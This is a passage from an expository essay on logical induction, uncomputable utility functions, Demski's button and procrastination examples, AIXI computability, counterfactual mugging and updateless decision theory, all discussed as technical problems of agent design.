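where the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as *n* grows. This is the averaging test for drift, which a mature inductor passes without being logically omniscient. Because the equality is only approximate, an agent that fails the test early on may simply be inexperienced.

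The same variable appears on both sides of the equation, so the theorem does not protect against a hardware fault like the overnight coin toss, which changes what the agent maximises, not its beliefs about X. The agent's estimates of X can remain excellent even after it stops acting on them.

A conditional version of the theorem comes closer to what Armstrong wanted. If an inductor conditions on the fact that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, it now assigns that statement a conditional probability of at least about 95%, even if the unconditional probability is low. The theorem covers only facts about the inductor's own later probabilities, whereas Armstrong's condition had to hold given any fact. It also needs a slightly blurred threshold in place of an exact one, because a statement about its own future probability can be false exactly when that probability is high.

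### No deadline

None of these theorems gives a useful date by which prices converge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every level of confidence below $1, such as 99¢, a day after which the theorem's price will stay above that level. If such a program existed, someone could determine whether any statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the statement's price. If the statement is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so for some level of confidence the price won't stay above that level after the calculated day. But no program can determine this for all statements. An agent therefore has no general way to know how close its present estimate is to the final one.

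The criterion also puts no constraint on any particular day. If every price in a logical inductor were changed to zero on day 23, the sequence would still qualify as a logical inductor, because traders could gain only a finite amount from that day's prices. The theorems would therefore guarantee nothing to an agent that had to make an irreversible choice on day 23.

An outside observer may not be able to judge the inductor from its record either. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine statements that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is tied to a different, very remote digit of π, and its statements are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. A reasoner that can't predict those digits should give each statement 50%. But each block is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so just after a true block, the reasoner will have given 50% to statements that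 were nearly all true.

The algorithm is also slow, because it simulates more and more traders and finds its prices by trying out candidates one after another. Garrabrant and colleagues say it isn't meant for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no program can carry out but whose basic idea of weighting many predictors by their success is now common in machine learning. They considered it an open, untested question whether a smaller market of simple traders would work well in some limited field.

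The algorithm also can't prioritize what matters to a decision, so there is no way to make it work on Act A before Goldbach's conjecture. It can supply the credence that the digit agent uses to decide whether to compute first, but it has no method for making that decision.

### Statements that the axioms never settle

An independent statement is one that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. If shares paid out only when a proof appeared, both the statement and its negation would be worthless. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, prices in such a market would reflect provability instead of truth. Logical induction avoids this because it values shares under every labelling of statements as true or false that has not yet been ruled out. In each labelling, either the statement or its negation is true, so their probabilities come to add up to 1.

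Traders can even profit from statements that never resolve. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20¢ and ten of ψ at 30¢, for $5 in total. When "φ or ψ" appears on the list, the holding is worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling.

The limiting price of an independent statement is always strictly between $0 and $1. If it sank to zero, a trader could buy one share at under 50¢, another at under 25¢, another at under 12.5¢ and so on. It would spend at most a dollar and end up with an unlimited number of shares in something that might be true. The minimum distance from $0 and $1 is smaller for statements that need a longer program to write them out.

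Neither the axioms nor the criterion determines where the price should settle between those extremes. In the two-trader market, "odd" cost 70¢ because the 60¢ trader came first on the list. With the traders in the opposite order, it would have cost 80¢. For a digit of π, the order stops mattering once the digit is proved. An independent statement can never be proved or disproved, so the arbitrary order of the traders can affect its price permanently.

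This can affect what an agent does. Suppose Act D is worth 100 if a certain program runs forever and 0 if it ever halts. The program does run forever, but the axioms can't prove it. Two agents with this same objective, both using logical inductors, might settle on 70 and 50 as the value of D. If the alternative were Act C, worth 60, the first agent would always choose D and the second would always choose C. Neither has violated the criterion or drifted from its objective. Their shared definition gives D a value of 100, but they have no proof that would lead them both to that value.

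For any fixed computable schedule of time limits, however fast the limits grow, the inductor eventually assigns a low probability to such a program halting within them. But it never becomes certain that the program will run forever.

In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a stronger requirement. A reasoner that checks more and more cases of a general claim, and finds that it holds in all of them, should approach certainty that the claim is true. That would bring both agents to 100. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no computable method can meet this requirement while also avoiding certainty about unproved statements and satisfying a weak coherence condition. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* reports a stronger obstacle. Probability functions of the kind that Gaifman studied with Marc Snir can't be defined in the language of arithmetic, let alone computed.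 It concludes that, as of June 2026, it is still unclear how to define a computable probability function that learns logically.

### Actions that nobody takes

Even with good probabilities for what its utility program returns, an agent can choose badly. To compare its options, it needs to estimate its utility supposing that it takes each one. The natural method uses conditional probability:

P(φ | ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ)

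*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and whose utility is the amount it takes. With some logical inductors, the agent fails to learn to take the $10.

Suppose the statement "the agent takes the ten" costs 1¢, and "the agent takes the ten and its utility is 10" costs 0.1¢. The probability of a utility of 10, given that the agent takes the ten, is then 10%. If the other 90% is on a utility of 0, taking the ten looks worth 1, so the agent takes the five. If the second price had been half a cent higher, at 0.6¢, taking the ten would have looked worth 6 and the agent would have taken it. The theorems allow errors in prices as long as the errors shrink over time, but the price of "the agent takes the ten" may shrink as well. The ratio of the two prices can then stay wrong indefinitely.

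Experience does not correct the error. If a trader bets on the payoff from taking the ten and the agent takes the five, the trader gets its money back. A trader that bets on an absurdly low payoff from the ten therefore never loses money, as long as its bets keep the agent from taking the ten.

The agent can easily avoid the problem in this example by proving that taking the ten yields ten and requiring its probabilities to be consistent with the proof. It is harder when the agent can't find such a proof and has to generalise from what happened before.

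One remedy, described in *Musings on Exploration*, is to force the agent to experiment by taking any action it becomes sufficiently certain it won't take. This keeps the probability of every action from vanishing, so bets about each action sometimes pay out. However, the agent occasionally does what it considers a bad idea, which is tolerable when the loss is $5 but not when the action could destroy the agent. The results can also mislead. If other agents respond to what they predict the agent will do, and they can't predict its experiments, an action taken as an experiment may have different consequences from the same action chosen on its merits.

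*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) builds testing into the definition of rational choice. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. Each hypothesis recommends options and predicts their rewards. The agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true. A hypothesis that wrongly undervalues the ten can't stop the agent from ever taking it, because the agent will also test a rival hypothesis that recommends the ten and will receive the predicted reward. This approach depends on the decision recurring, so it offers little to an agent that has to choose once, using an estimate it has never been able to test.

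## Objectives that no finite computation can settle

Act D is worth 100 only if a certain program runs forever, and running the program can never show that it does. A finite calculation, by contrast, can determine the 87,653rd digit of π. In either case, someone might say that the agent needs "unlimited time" to work out what its objective implies. That phrase covers four different conditions, and what the agent can know when it has to act depends on which one it is in.

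### Slow, one-sided, convergent and unprovable

An objective is computable if some program can take any outcome and any margin of error, always halt, and return the outcome's value to within that margin. The program may be far too slow to use, as a search of the full game tree is in chess, but it will eventually finish, and an agent can often estimate when.

A one-sided search can settle a question in only one direction. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. A program can test the even numbers in turn, since each has only finitely many possible pairs to check, and halt if it finds one with no such pair. If the conjecture is false, the program will eventually halt, but if it is true, the program will run forever, and an agent can never be sure of the answer just by watching the program.

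A long run without a counterexample can also mislead. The logarithmic integral is a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Up to 10¹⁹ the estimate never falls below the true count, but mathematicians have proved that it does near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking web page.

Nobody appears to have published a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, or a counterexample, by early December 2026. That could change quickly. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another old conjecture about primes.

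A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle one search but not the general problem. Computability is a property of a whole family of questions, because any single yes-or-no question is answered correctly either by a program that just prints "yes" or by one that just prints "no". One family that isn't computable is "does this program ever halt?", asked of every program. If some program H always answered correctly, a programmer could write another program that runs H on its own code, then loops forever if H answers "yes" and halts if H answers "no". H would be wrong about that program, so H can't exist. An objective that assigns one value to programs that halt and another to programs that don't is therefore not computable, however many individual cases mathematicians settle.

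Some objectives are even harder because the evidence can reverse more than once. Suppose Act E is worth 100 if program *p* halts and program *q* doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The natural guess starts at 0, rises to 100 if *p* halts, and returns to 0 for good if *q* halts. The guess is eventually right, but an agent whose current guess is 100 can't tell whether that guess will change again.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a function *f* limit computable if some program φ produces guesses that converge to it:

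lim φ(*x*, *k*) = *f*(*x*) as *k* → ∞

Here *x* is the outcome and *k* is the number of steps the program has run. They compare φ to an algorithm that the user can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but the user doesn't know whether it has. A logical inductor's final price for a statement is of this kind, and the guesses at that price may change any number of times.

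Limit-computable functions are the hardest functions that an ordinary computer can approach by successive guesses. Suppose an objective scores an outcome 100 if a certain program prints the digit 7 infinitely often. Each new 7 suggests that more will follow, until a long gap suggests that they have stopped. No single method of guessing converges to the right answer for every program. Even an imaginary machine with an oracle, a component that correctly answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts, could only run a one-sided search. It could check repeatedly whether the program will print another 7, but it would finish only if the answer were "no" at some point.

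Independence is a different sort of obstacle, because a statement is independent only relative to a particular set of axioms. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, arithmetic can disprove it, since checking a counterexample takes finitely many steps. So if the conjecture were independent of the axioms, it would be true. An agent restricted to those axioms could never prove it, although an agent with stronger axioms might. No finite check could confirm or refute the twin prime conjecture, so learning that it was independent would not reveal whether it was true.

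For any axioms that a program can list and that prove only true statements about programs, some programs run forever without the axioms being able to prove it. The program in Act D is an example. If the axioms could prove of every non-halting program that it never halts, an agent could run any program while searching for such a proof, and either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

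### What a known deadline would change

If an objective is limit-computable but not computable, no program can compute how long the agent must run for its guesses to settle within any given margin. Suppose a program B took an outcome *x* and a margin ε and always returned a number of steps after which the guesses stay within ε of the final value. The agent could then compute B(*x*, ε), run φ for that many steps and stop with a value accurate to within ε. Both calculations always halt, so the objective would be computable.

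By the same argument, if an objective is limit computable but not computable, no such program B exists. For each outcome, some number of steps is enough, but no general method finds that number. An agent with such an objective therefore cannot reliably follow an instruction such as "think until you know what your objective implies, then act". It will either stop at an arbitrary point or sometimes fail to stop.

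A bound for one particular question can still be very useful. If someone proved that any counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture must be smaller than 10³⁰, an agent could settle the conjecture with a finite, though enormous, search.

### A button that someone has to press once

These classes matter to value theory because some simple preferences are not computable. The main example, from Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), is an agent with a button it can press on any day. The agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does.

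We can write each possible history as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that computes the utility must give its answer after reading finitely many digits. If it correctly returns a value close to −10 for the string 0000… after reading the first thousand digits, it must return the same value for a history with a thousand zeros followed by a 1, because the digits it read are identical. The correct value for that history is 10. A program that reads a million digits makes the same mistake when the press comes after day one million.

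The example illustrates the general rule that a computable utility function must be continuous. Continuity here means that if two histories agree for long enough, their utilities must be close. For example, the utility function is continuous if pressing on day *t* is worth 2⁻ᵗ and never pressing is worth 0. After seven idle days, the utility can be at most 2⁻⁸, so a program can stop there and be accurate to within 0.01. In Demski's version, the possible utilities still differ by 20 after any number of idle days.

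Relabelling the histories doesn't help much. Someone could add a first digit that is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does, so that a program could read the utility from that digit. But the new notation also allows a 1 followed by zeros forever. This string describes no possible history, because its first digit indicates a press that the later digits never record. Demski challenges critics to find a notation that makes the utility computable, covers every history and leaves no invalid strings.

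One reader suggested a model with only two possible worlds, "pressed" and "not pressed". Demski replied that an agent can only observe whether the button was pressed on a given day, so its model of the world needs to include days.

An agent can use a utility function that it can't compute, because it can often compare actions without calculating what either is worth. A commander can see that holding a bridge improves the army's chances without having any figure for the probability of winning the war. The button agent's choice is even easier. Pressing today is certain to bring 10, and nothing is worth more, so the agent knows what to do even though no program can evaluate every history.

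### Valuing events instead of whole worlds

Demski's alternative is to stop treating complete histories as the things that have utilities. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework, which takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, starts from events, meaning propositions that an agent can consider, such as "I press the button this week". Agents can combine events with "and", "or" and "not". Each event E has a probability P(E) and a value U(E), which is how good the agent expects things to be if E is true. The values have to fit together. For any other event A,

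U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E)

In ordinary decision theory, this equation follows from the utilities of the worlds in which E is true. Jeffrey and Bolker take it as a basic requirement on values, without assigning utilities to worlds. A world would be an event so specific that it settled everything, but their axioms assume that every event can be divided further.

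Demski illustrates this with an agent that initially gives probability ½ to never pressing the button and 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ to pressing it on day *t*. The probabilities for the individual days are ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on, which add up to the other ½. After *n* days without a press, the days still to come have a total probability of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. The chance that the agent ever presses the button is then

2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ / (½ + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

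and its expected utility is 20 times that chance, minus 10.

| Idle days | Chance of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

The equation for events gives the same figures. Let E be "no press in the first three days", which has probability 9/16, and let A be "the agent presses eventually". Then "E and A" has probability 1/16 and value 10, while "E and not A" has probability ½ and value −10. The value of E is (10/16 − 5) / (9/16), or about −7.8.

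Each step takes a little arithmetic and doesn't require inspecting an infinite history, so the agent can keep its estimate up to date even though no program computes the underlying utility function. The table is closer to what a pessimistic onlooker would calculate, since an agent that controlled the button would press it on the first day. Demski notes that anyone with a probability distribution and a utility function over worlds can convert them into Jeffrey-Bolker values. But an agent can have computable values for events without having a computable utility function over worlds.

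### Kosoy's objections

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Demski's post and found its case weak. Kosoy accepts that computable utility functions have to be continuous but sees no demonstrated need for uncomputable ones. Researchers still don't thoroughly understand rational agents with computable utilities, so Kosoy thinks they should study that simpler case before deciding which generalisations are worth having.

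Demski answered that the aim is to describe the widest range of preferences that nobody can exploit, to avoid ruling out some that people really have. Preferences about survival may be among them. If a utility function is continuous, a flourishing civilisation that eventually dies out must be almost as good as one that lasts forever, provided it lasts for some long enough finite time. Plenty of people would reject that for any finite time. This doesn't prove that their considered preferences are discontinuous, but it makes discontinuous preferences seem less artificial than the button example does. Demski also admitted to having done nothing yet to confirm that the extra generality would help.

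Kosoy's second objection is that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. An agent receives a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward for taking it at time *t* is 1 − 1/*t*. Acting at time 2 earns 0.5, and acting at time 100 earns 0.99. The agent always earns more by waiting one more step, but it earns nothing if it waits forever. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require utility functions to be continuous, and prove that an optimal policy then exists.

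Demski responds by giving up on the best policy and aiming for a limited loss. An agent willing to lose 0.01 can decide to act at time 100, but it has to stick to that decision. If it reconsiders at each step, waiting one more step is always better, so it never acts and ends up with nothing. This agent has no logical or empirical uncertainty, and its objective never changes.

The third objection is that the value of an event can be uncomputable too, even when beliefs about every finite stretch of days are computable. This challenges the main advantage of valuing events. Demski's figures were easy to calculate because the initial probabilities were convenient. Kosoy describes a case in which someone writes a random program by tossing a coin for each bit, and the button goes down on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. The probabilities for any finite number of days are computable.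 But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, a number known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can calculate it to every desired accuracy.

An agent can still approach Chaitin's constant from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding up the probabilities of those that have halted. The sum only rises, but the agent never knows how far it is below the constant. The search is therefore still one-sided in this case, even after moving from worlds to events.

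Demski's preferred version relies on logical induction and doesn't require the agent's estimates to equal the true conditional expectations. This gives the agent a number to act on every day. But Kosoy objects that the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms don't specify the language of the propositions or how an agent should revise their values after an observation, and that nobody has proved that an agent built this way would perform well. The last objection seems right, because the theorems about logical inductors guarantee eventual good behaviour for many provable patterns, but the button depends on something they don't cover.

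### Computable objectives without a computable best act

Restricting agents to computable objectives, as Kosoy prefers, would remove the puzzle about the button, but it would not make the best action computable. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Later rewards count for less, so those in the distant future can hardly affect the total.

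In its original form, AIXI is not even limit computable. Leike and Hutter trace this to two causes. One is the original formula for the value of a policy, which assumes that the interaction with the environment goes on forever and so has to deal with programs that may stop. The other is ties between actions. Suppose two actions are each worth exactly 60. The agent's estimates might be 59.9 and 60.1 at one stage and 60.01 and 59.99 later. Either action would be fine, but finding out that they are equal could take forever, and the agent's choice could keep switching until then.

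A different formula for value avoids the assumption about running forever. The agent can handle ties by accepting a small loss and switching actions only when the alternative leads by more than a fixed margin. It stops switching once its estimates have settled to well within that margin. Leike and Hutter prove that a version of AIXI that is optimal to within any chosen ε is limit computable. It is still not computable, so the agent can't tell when it has reached its final choice. If the agent already knows its environment and that environment is computable, a nearly optimal policy is computable, so most of the difficulty comes from the agent's beliefs rather than its objective.

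Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a similar pattern for two agents that seek information instead of reward. Over finite horizons, their nearly optimal policies are limit computable.

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function. Some of the programs that AIXI considers as hypotheses make predictions for a while and then stop, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Wyeth and Hutter therefore have to decide how to value a history when a hypothesis describes only its beginning. One interpretation is that the agent dies at that point, and its utility function has to assign a value to the shortened history. The other is that the history continues but the hypothesis gives no information about the rest. Under the second interpretation, they consider an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

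The choice between these interpretations can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a safe action always brings a reward of 1. A risky action brings 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50% chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The agent gives weight ½ to the first reward, ¼ to the second, ⅛ to the third and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If stopping means death, always choosing the risky action is worth

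2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = 2/3

so the agent should play safe. If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward for the missing steps. Since the only rewards in this example are 1 and 2, the missing steps count for 1 each. That adds another 2/3, the risky action comes to 4/3, and the agent should choose it. The rewards, their weights and the hypothesis are the same in both calculations.

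The pessimistic interpretation has a computational advantage. If programs can approach both a continuous utility function and the agent's probabilities from below, then a program can also approach the value of the best policy from below. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter leave utility functions that are harder to compute for future work, so their results don't yet cover an agent with Demski's button.

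### Postponing forever

Demski points out that the simple button causes no practical problem, because an agent with any doubt about its future behavior will press immediately. The difficulty arises when waiting has a benefit. Suppose pressing is worth 10, minus a penalty of 3 if a certain program hasn't halted yet, so pressing today is worth 7. The program will run forever, but the agent can't prove this from its axioms.

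Suppose the agent gives probability 0.1 to the program never halting. It spreads another 0.1 over particular days, with 0.05 on the first, 0.025 on the second and so on. The remaining 0.8 goes to the program halting on some day, but not to any particular day. These probabilities break no rule that applies to a finite number of statements. They violate only the further requirement that the probability of halting on "some day" equal the total for all the individual days, and a bookmaker would need infinitely many bets to profit from that violation. A logical inductor, which never becomes certain that such a program runs forever, can end up in a similar position.

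After *n* days of waiting, the agent's credence that the program will halt is

(0.8 + 0.1 × 2⁻ⁿ) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2⁻ⁿ)

which starts at 0.9 and never falls below 8/9. Waiting for the free press is therefore worth 8 at first and never less than about 7.8, compared with 7 for pressing today. Waiting for a fixed number of days and then paying is worth at most 7.3. So every day the agent waits, and it ends up with −10.

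Its objective was the same on each of those days. Its credences also pass the averaging test for drift. On the first day, there is a 0.05 chance that the program halts, which would raise the credence to 1, and a 0.95 chance that it doesn't, which would lower the credence to about 0.895. The average is 0.9, the same as the starting credence. The agent is wrong about a mathematical fact and will not be corrected however long it waits.

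Demski compares this state of mind to believing in nonstandard numbers. The axioms of arithmetic describe 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they are also true of structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, a program that never halts on any ordinary day can still halt on a "day" after all of them. The unattached 0.8 is in effect probability assigned to such a day.

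The original procrastination paradox reaches the same result with proofs instead of probabilities. There is one agent for each day, and each gets 1 if it or any later agent presses the button. Each agent presses unless it can prove that a later agent will. The first agent reasons that the second will either press or have a proof that a later agent will. Since the first agent trusts the second agent's proofs, it concludes that someone after it will press, so it doesn't. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the mistake to an endless sequence of logical systems that each treat the next one as sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true.

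Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such sequences. If each theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, all of them are true only of nonstandard structures. The agents can therefore all conclude, without contradiction, that someone will press the button, even though nobody presses it on any finitely numbered day.

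Demski regards endless postponement as an alignment problem if it happens in a system that people have built, and suggests that the system should learn from people who can see it stalling. Those people would first have to tell whether the agent was stalling or had stopped caring about the button, since it would be idle either way. A proof from stronger axioms that the program never halts could distinguish the two. An agent that accepted the proof and still had its original objective would give up the 3 and press the button that day.

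## When learning a mathematical fact changes the best policy

If the button agent learned that the program never halts, it would stop waiting and press the button, as its earlier selves would have wanted. In other cases, an agent can have good reason to stop its later self from acting on a mathematical fact, even though both have the same utility function. Such an agent lacks reflective stability, which means it would change its present design if it could rewrite itself.

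The standard example is counterfactual mugging. The original version used a coin toss, which *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaced with a digit of π. A reliable predictor picks a digit that the agent has not calculated. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been odd. The agent knows these rules in advance and cares only about money.

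Before anyone calculates the digit, being willing to pay is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

and refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent finds that the digit is odd, paying costs $100 and brings nothing back. The earlier agent therefore wants to bind the later one, and would do so at any credence in "odd" below 100/101, or about 99%.

None of the tests for drift detects a problem here. The agent expects to value a willingness to pay at either −100 or 10,000 after the calculation, and the average of these is 4,950, the value it assigns now. It also meets Armstrong's stricter condition, because it already values paying at −100 on the assumption that the digit is odd. The agent's earlier and later selves agree about what paying brings in each case, but the later self makes its choice only in the odd case, when the $10,000 is unavailable.

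cousin_it (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, restates the problem with two separate programs. An AI has to write a successor that will face the predictor, and the AI keeps the proceeds. The successor will be able to calculate the digit, but the AI can't. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays, and that decision amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 on "even" and loses $100 on "odd". An AI that makes sensible bets on digits should write a successor that pays, even if the successor will find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

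### What the predictor has to work out

The offer depends on what the agent would have done if an even digit had been odd, which is a strange thing to ask about a mathematical truth. An agent could calculate the digit and pay only if it is even. When the digit is odd, this agent refuses and loses nothing. When the digit is even, a predictor that ran the agent's program would find that it calculates "even" and pays, so the agent would collect $10,000 without risking $100.

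Nesov's predictor prevents this by editing the program before running it. Wherever the program would calculate whether the digit is odd, the predictor inserts the answer "odd". The edited program does not pay, so the agent gets nothing.

Some programs have no convenient place to make that edit. A commenter asked Nesov how the predictor would work out what an agent would do if 0 were odd, and argued that the answer must depend on arbitrary details of the predictor. The same commenter pointed out that the difficulty disappears if the agent is told the digit instead of calculating it. How a program responds to the message "odd" is an ordinary fact about the program, whatever the digit is. That version still creates the conflict between the two selves, provided the agent believes the message.

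### Choosing the policy in advance

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the conflict. A policy is a rule that gives an action for everything the agent might observe. Most decision theories have the agent revise its probabilities and then choose an action. An updateless agent keeps its prior, meaning the probabilities it started with, and follows the policy *q* that maximises

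Σ P₀(*w* | *q*) × U(*w*)

where P₀ is the prior and the sum runs over possible worlds *w*. Here "pay if asked" scores 4,950 and "refuse" scores 0. The agent pays, so its earlier self has no need to bind it.

In the first version of Dai's theory, an agent chooses each response separately. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows how that can go wrong. An agent chooses a red or green button twice, and the experimenters erase its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If its prior makes red likely enough on the other occasion, red has the higher expected payoff on this one too. In 2010 Dai changed the theory to score whole policies, which makes pressing green both times the best choice.

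An updateless agent can still learn. The digit agent's original problem had no predictor, and the best policy at even odds was to calculate the digit and act on the result, so an updateless agent would do that like any other agent. In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky describes learning as responding to information the way one's past self would have wanted. On this view, an agent never needs to avoid information, because information can't make it act against its past self's wishes.

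*Embedded Agency* gives a more familiar case with the same structure. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it. If she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low cards too, even though once she has drawn a low card, showing it would be better for her.

### Probabilities as degrees of caring

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen offers an explanation of why the two selves conflict. An agent that gives the odd and even worlds equal probability will sacrifice $100 in one to gain $10,000 in the other. After it has calculated "odd", it won't sacrifice anything for the even world. Its probabilities therefore act as a measure of how much it cares about each world. On this reading, calculating the digit changes what the agent cares about, and the earlier agent wants to bind the later one for the same reason it would want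 to bind anyone with different aims.

*The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* describes a version in which the agent, by stipulation, cares equally about two worlds. In one, the agent decides whether to pay $10. In the other, the predictor decides whether to give the agent $100. The agent therefore pays and comes out $90 ahead in total. We can at least imagine that both worlds exist when the problem uses a coin, but when it uses a digit of π, one of the worlds contains a contradiction, so nobody receives any money there.

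The opposing view is that the later agent has only learned something. Even cousin_it, who argued for a fixed prior over mathematics, was startled that such a prior would commit an AI to accepting bargains for the sake of copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. One reply was that mathematical statements describe worlds and aren't themselves things to care about. Another compared learning a logical fact to resolving uncertainty about how one's own utility function is defined, and leaned towards refusing to pay.

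That comparison fits the digit agent, whose objective is a definition that refers to π. If every change in probability were a change in caring, the agent would care about something new each time it made progress in working out its objective. Improving its estimate of the same objective would then be no different from value drift.

In the mugging, the agent's earlier and later selves rank the outcomes identically, since each prefers more money to less. They differ only in how much weight they give to the even world. If the objective is the ranking of outcomes, it has not drifted, although the same choices would also fit a description in which it had. Whether we call this change learning or drift, the earlier self still has a reason to bind the later one, so a constant utility function is not enough for reflective stability.

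A symmetrical offer makes it harder to insist that the agent should just act on what it knows. Whether the digit is odd or even, the predictor asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the parity been different. At the moment of payment, the $100 looks just as wasted as before, but an agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses ends up with nothing.

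### Thin logical priors

Before a coin toss, an agent can write one instruction for heads and another for tails. It can't do this for all of mathematics, because its later selves will run computations whose results it can't list. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

Benson-Tilsen's open problem is to find a prior that avoids this. The prior has to be computable, and computing it more precisely must not bring in new logical facts, meaning that it must not start to penalise worlds in which those facts are false. It also has to predict the consequences of different policies well enough for the agent to choose between them, and let the agent benefit from its later computations.

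In the mugging, an agent with such a prior would permanently assign 50% to "odd", but it would also recognise that willingness to pay brings $10,000 if the digit is even. The prior may include some mathematics from the start. An agent that has always known a digit is odd will refuse a mugging based on that digit, but none of its earlier selves thought paying was a good deal.

Benson-Tilsen calls this a thin prior, to distinguish it from a small one. A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once. The agent uses these beliefs to choose which computations to run, and the results determine which it runs next. Such an agent is probably stable, but this is unhelpful because we can say only that its later behaviour is whatever seemed best at one early moment.

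A logical inductor is not thin, because its traders keep calculating. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with a universal inductor, a variant that receives no proofs. It assumes some axioms of arithmetic and estimates the probability that the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1. On day 10 its estimate is about 50%. By day 10¹⁰⁰ its estimate under the same assumption is close to 0 or 1, because the traders have calculated the digit. After that, it can't reasonably estimate what it would have believed if the calculation had come out differently.

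Attempts to fix this have had little success. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that its construction fails to distinguish ignorance of which axioms hold from ignorance of what computations return. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) offers a partial substitute, but it assumes we already have a sound way to reason about actions an agent doesn't take. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether full updatelessness is achievable.

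### How long to stay bound by early ignorance

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a compromise in which the agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses it to choose a policy that can use later discoveries. In the mugging, the agent will choose to pay if the inductor stops before its traders have calculated the digit. Demski would still like some way to make the chosen policies understandable, so that the agent isn't picking programs blindly.

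The stopping day matters. If the inductor runs for too long, it calculates the digit and the agent refuses to pay. If it stops too early, its beliefs may be almost arbitrary, since the theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day. If its price for "odd" were 99.9¢, a policy of paying would have an expected value of 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −89.9. The agent would then commit to refusing an offer worth 4,950 at a sensible credence. Demski and colleagues call such early beliefs "terrible" and doubt that the agent should keep commitments based on them.

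Soto argues that no general rule can settle how much an agent should let its actions depend on what it learns. More dependence helps the agent respond correctly in some situations but allows other agents to exploit it in different ones. The agent has to use its prior to judge whether responding wrongly or being exploited is the greater risk, before it knows whether that prior is any good.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates the cost of never updating. In this version, the predictor returns every week with the same offer about the same digit. Under the agent's prior, each offer is worth as much as the first, so an updateless agent pays every week. After 100 weeks it has spent $10,000 because of a possibility it ruled out long ago.

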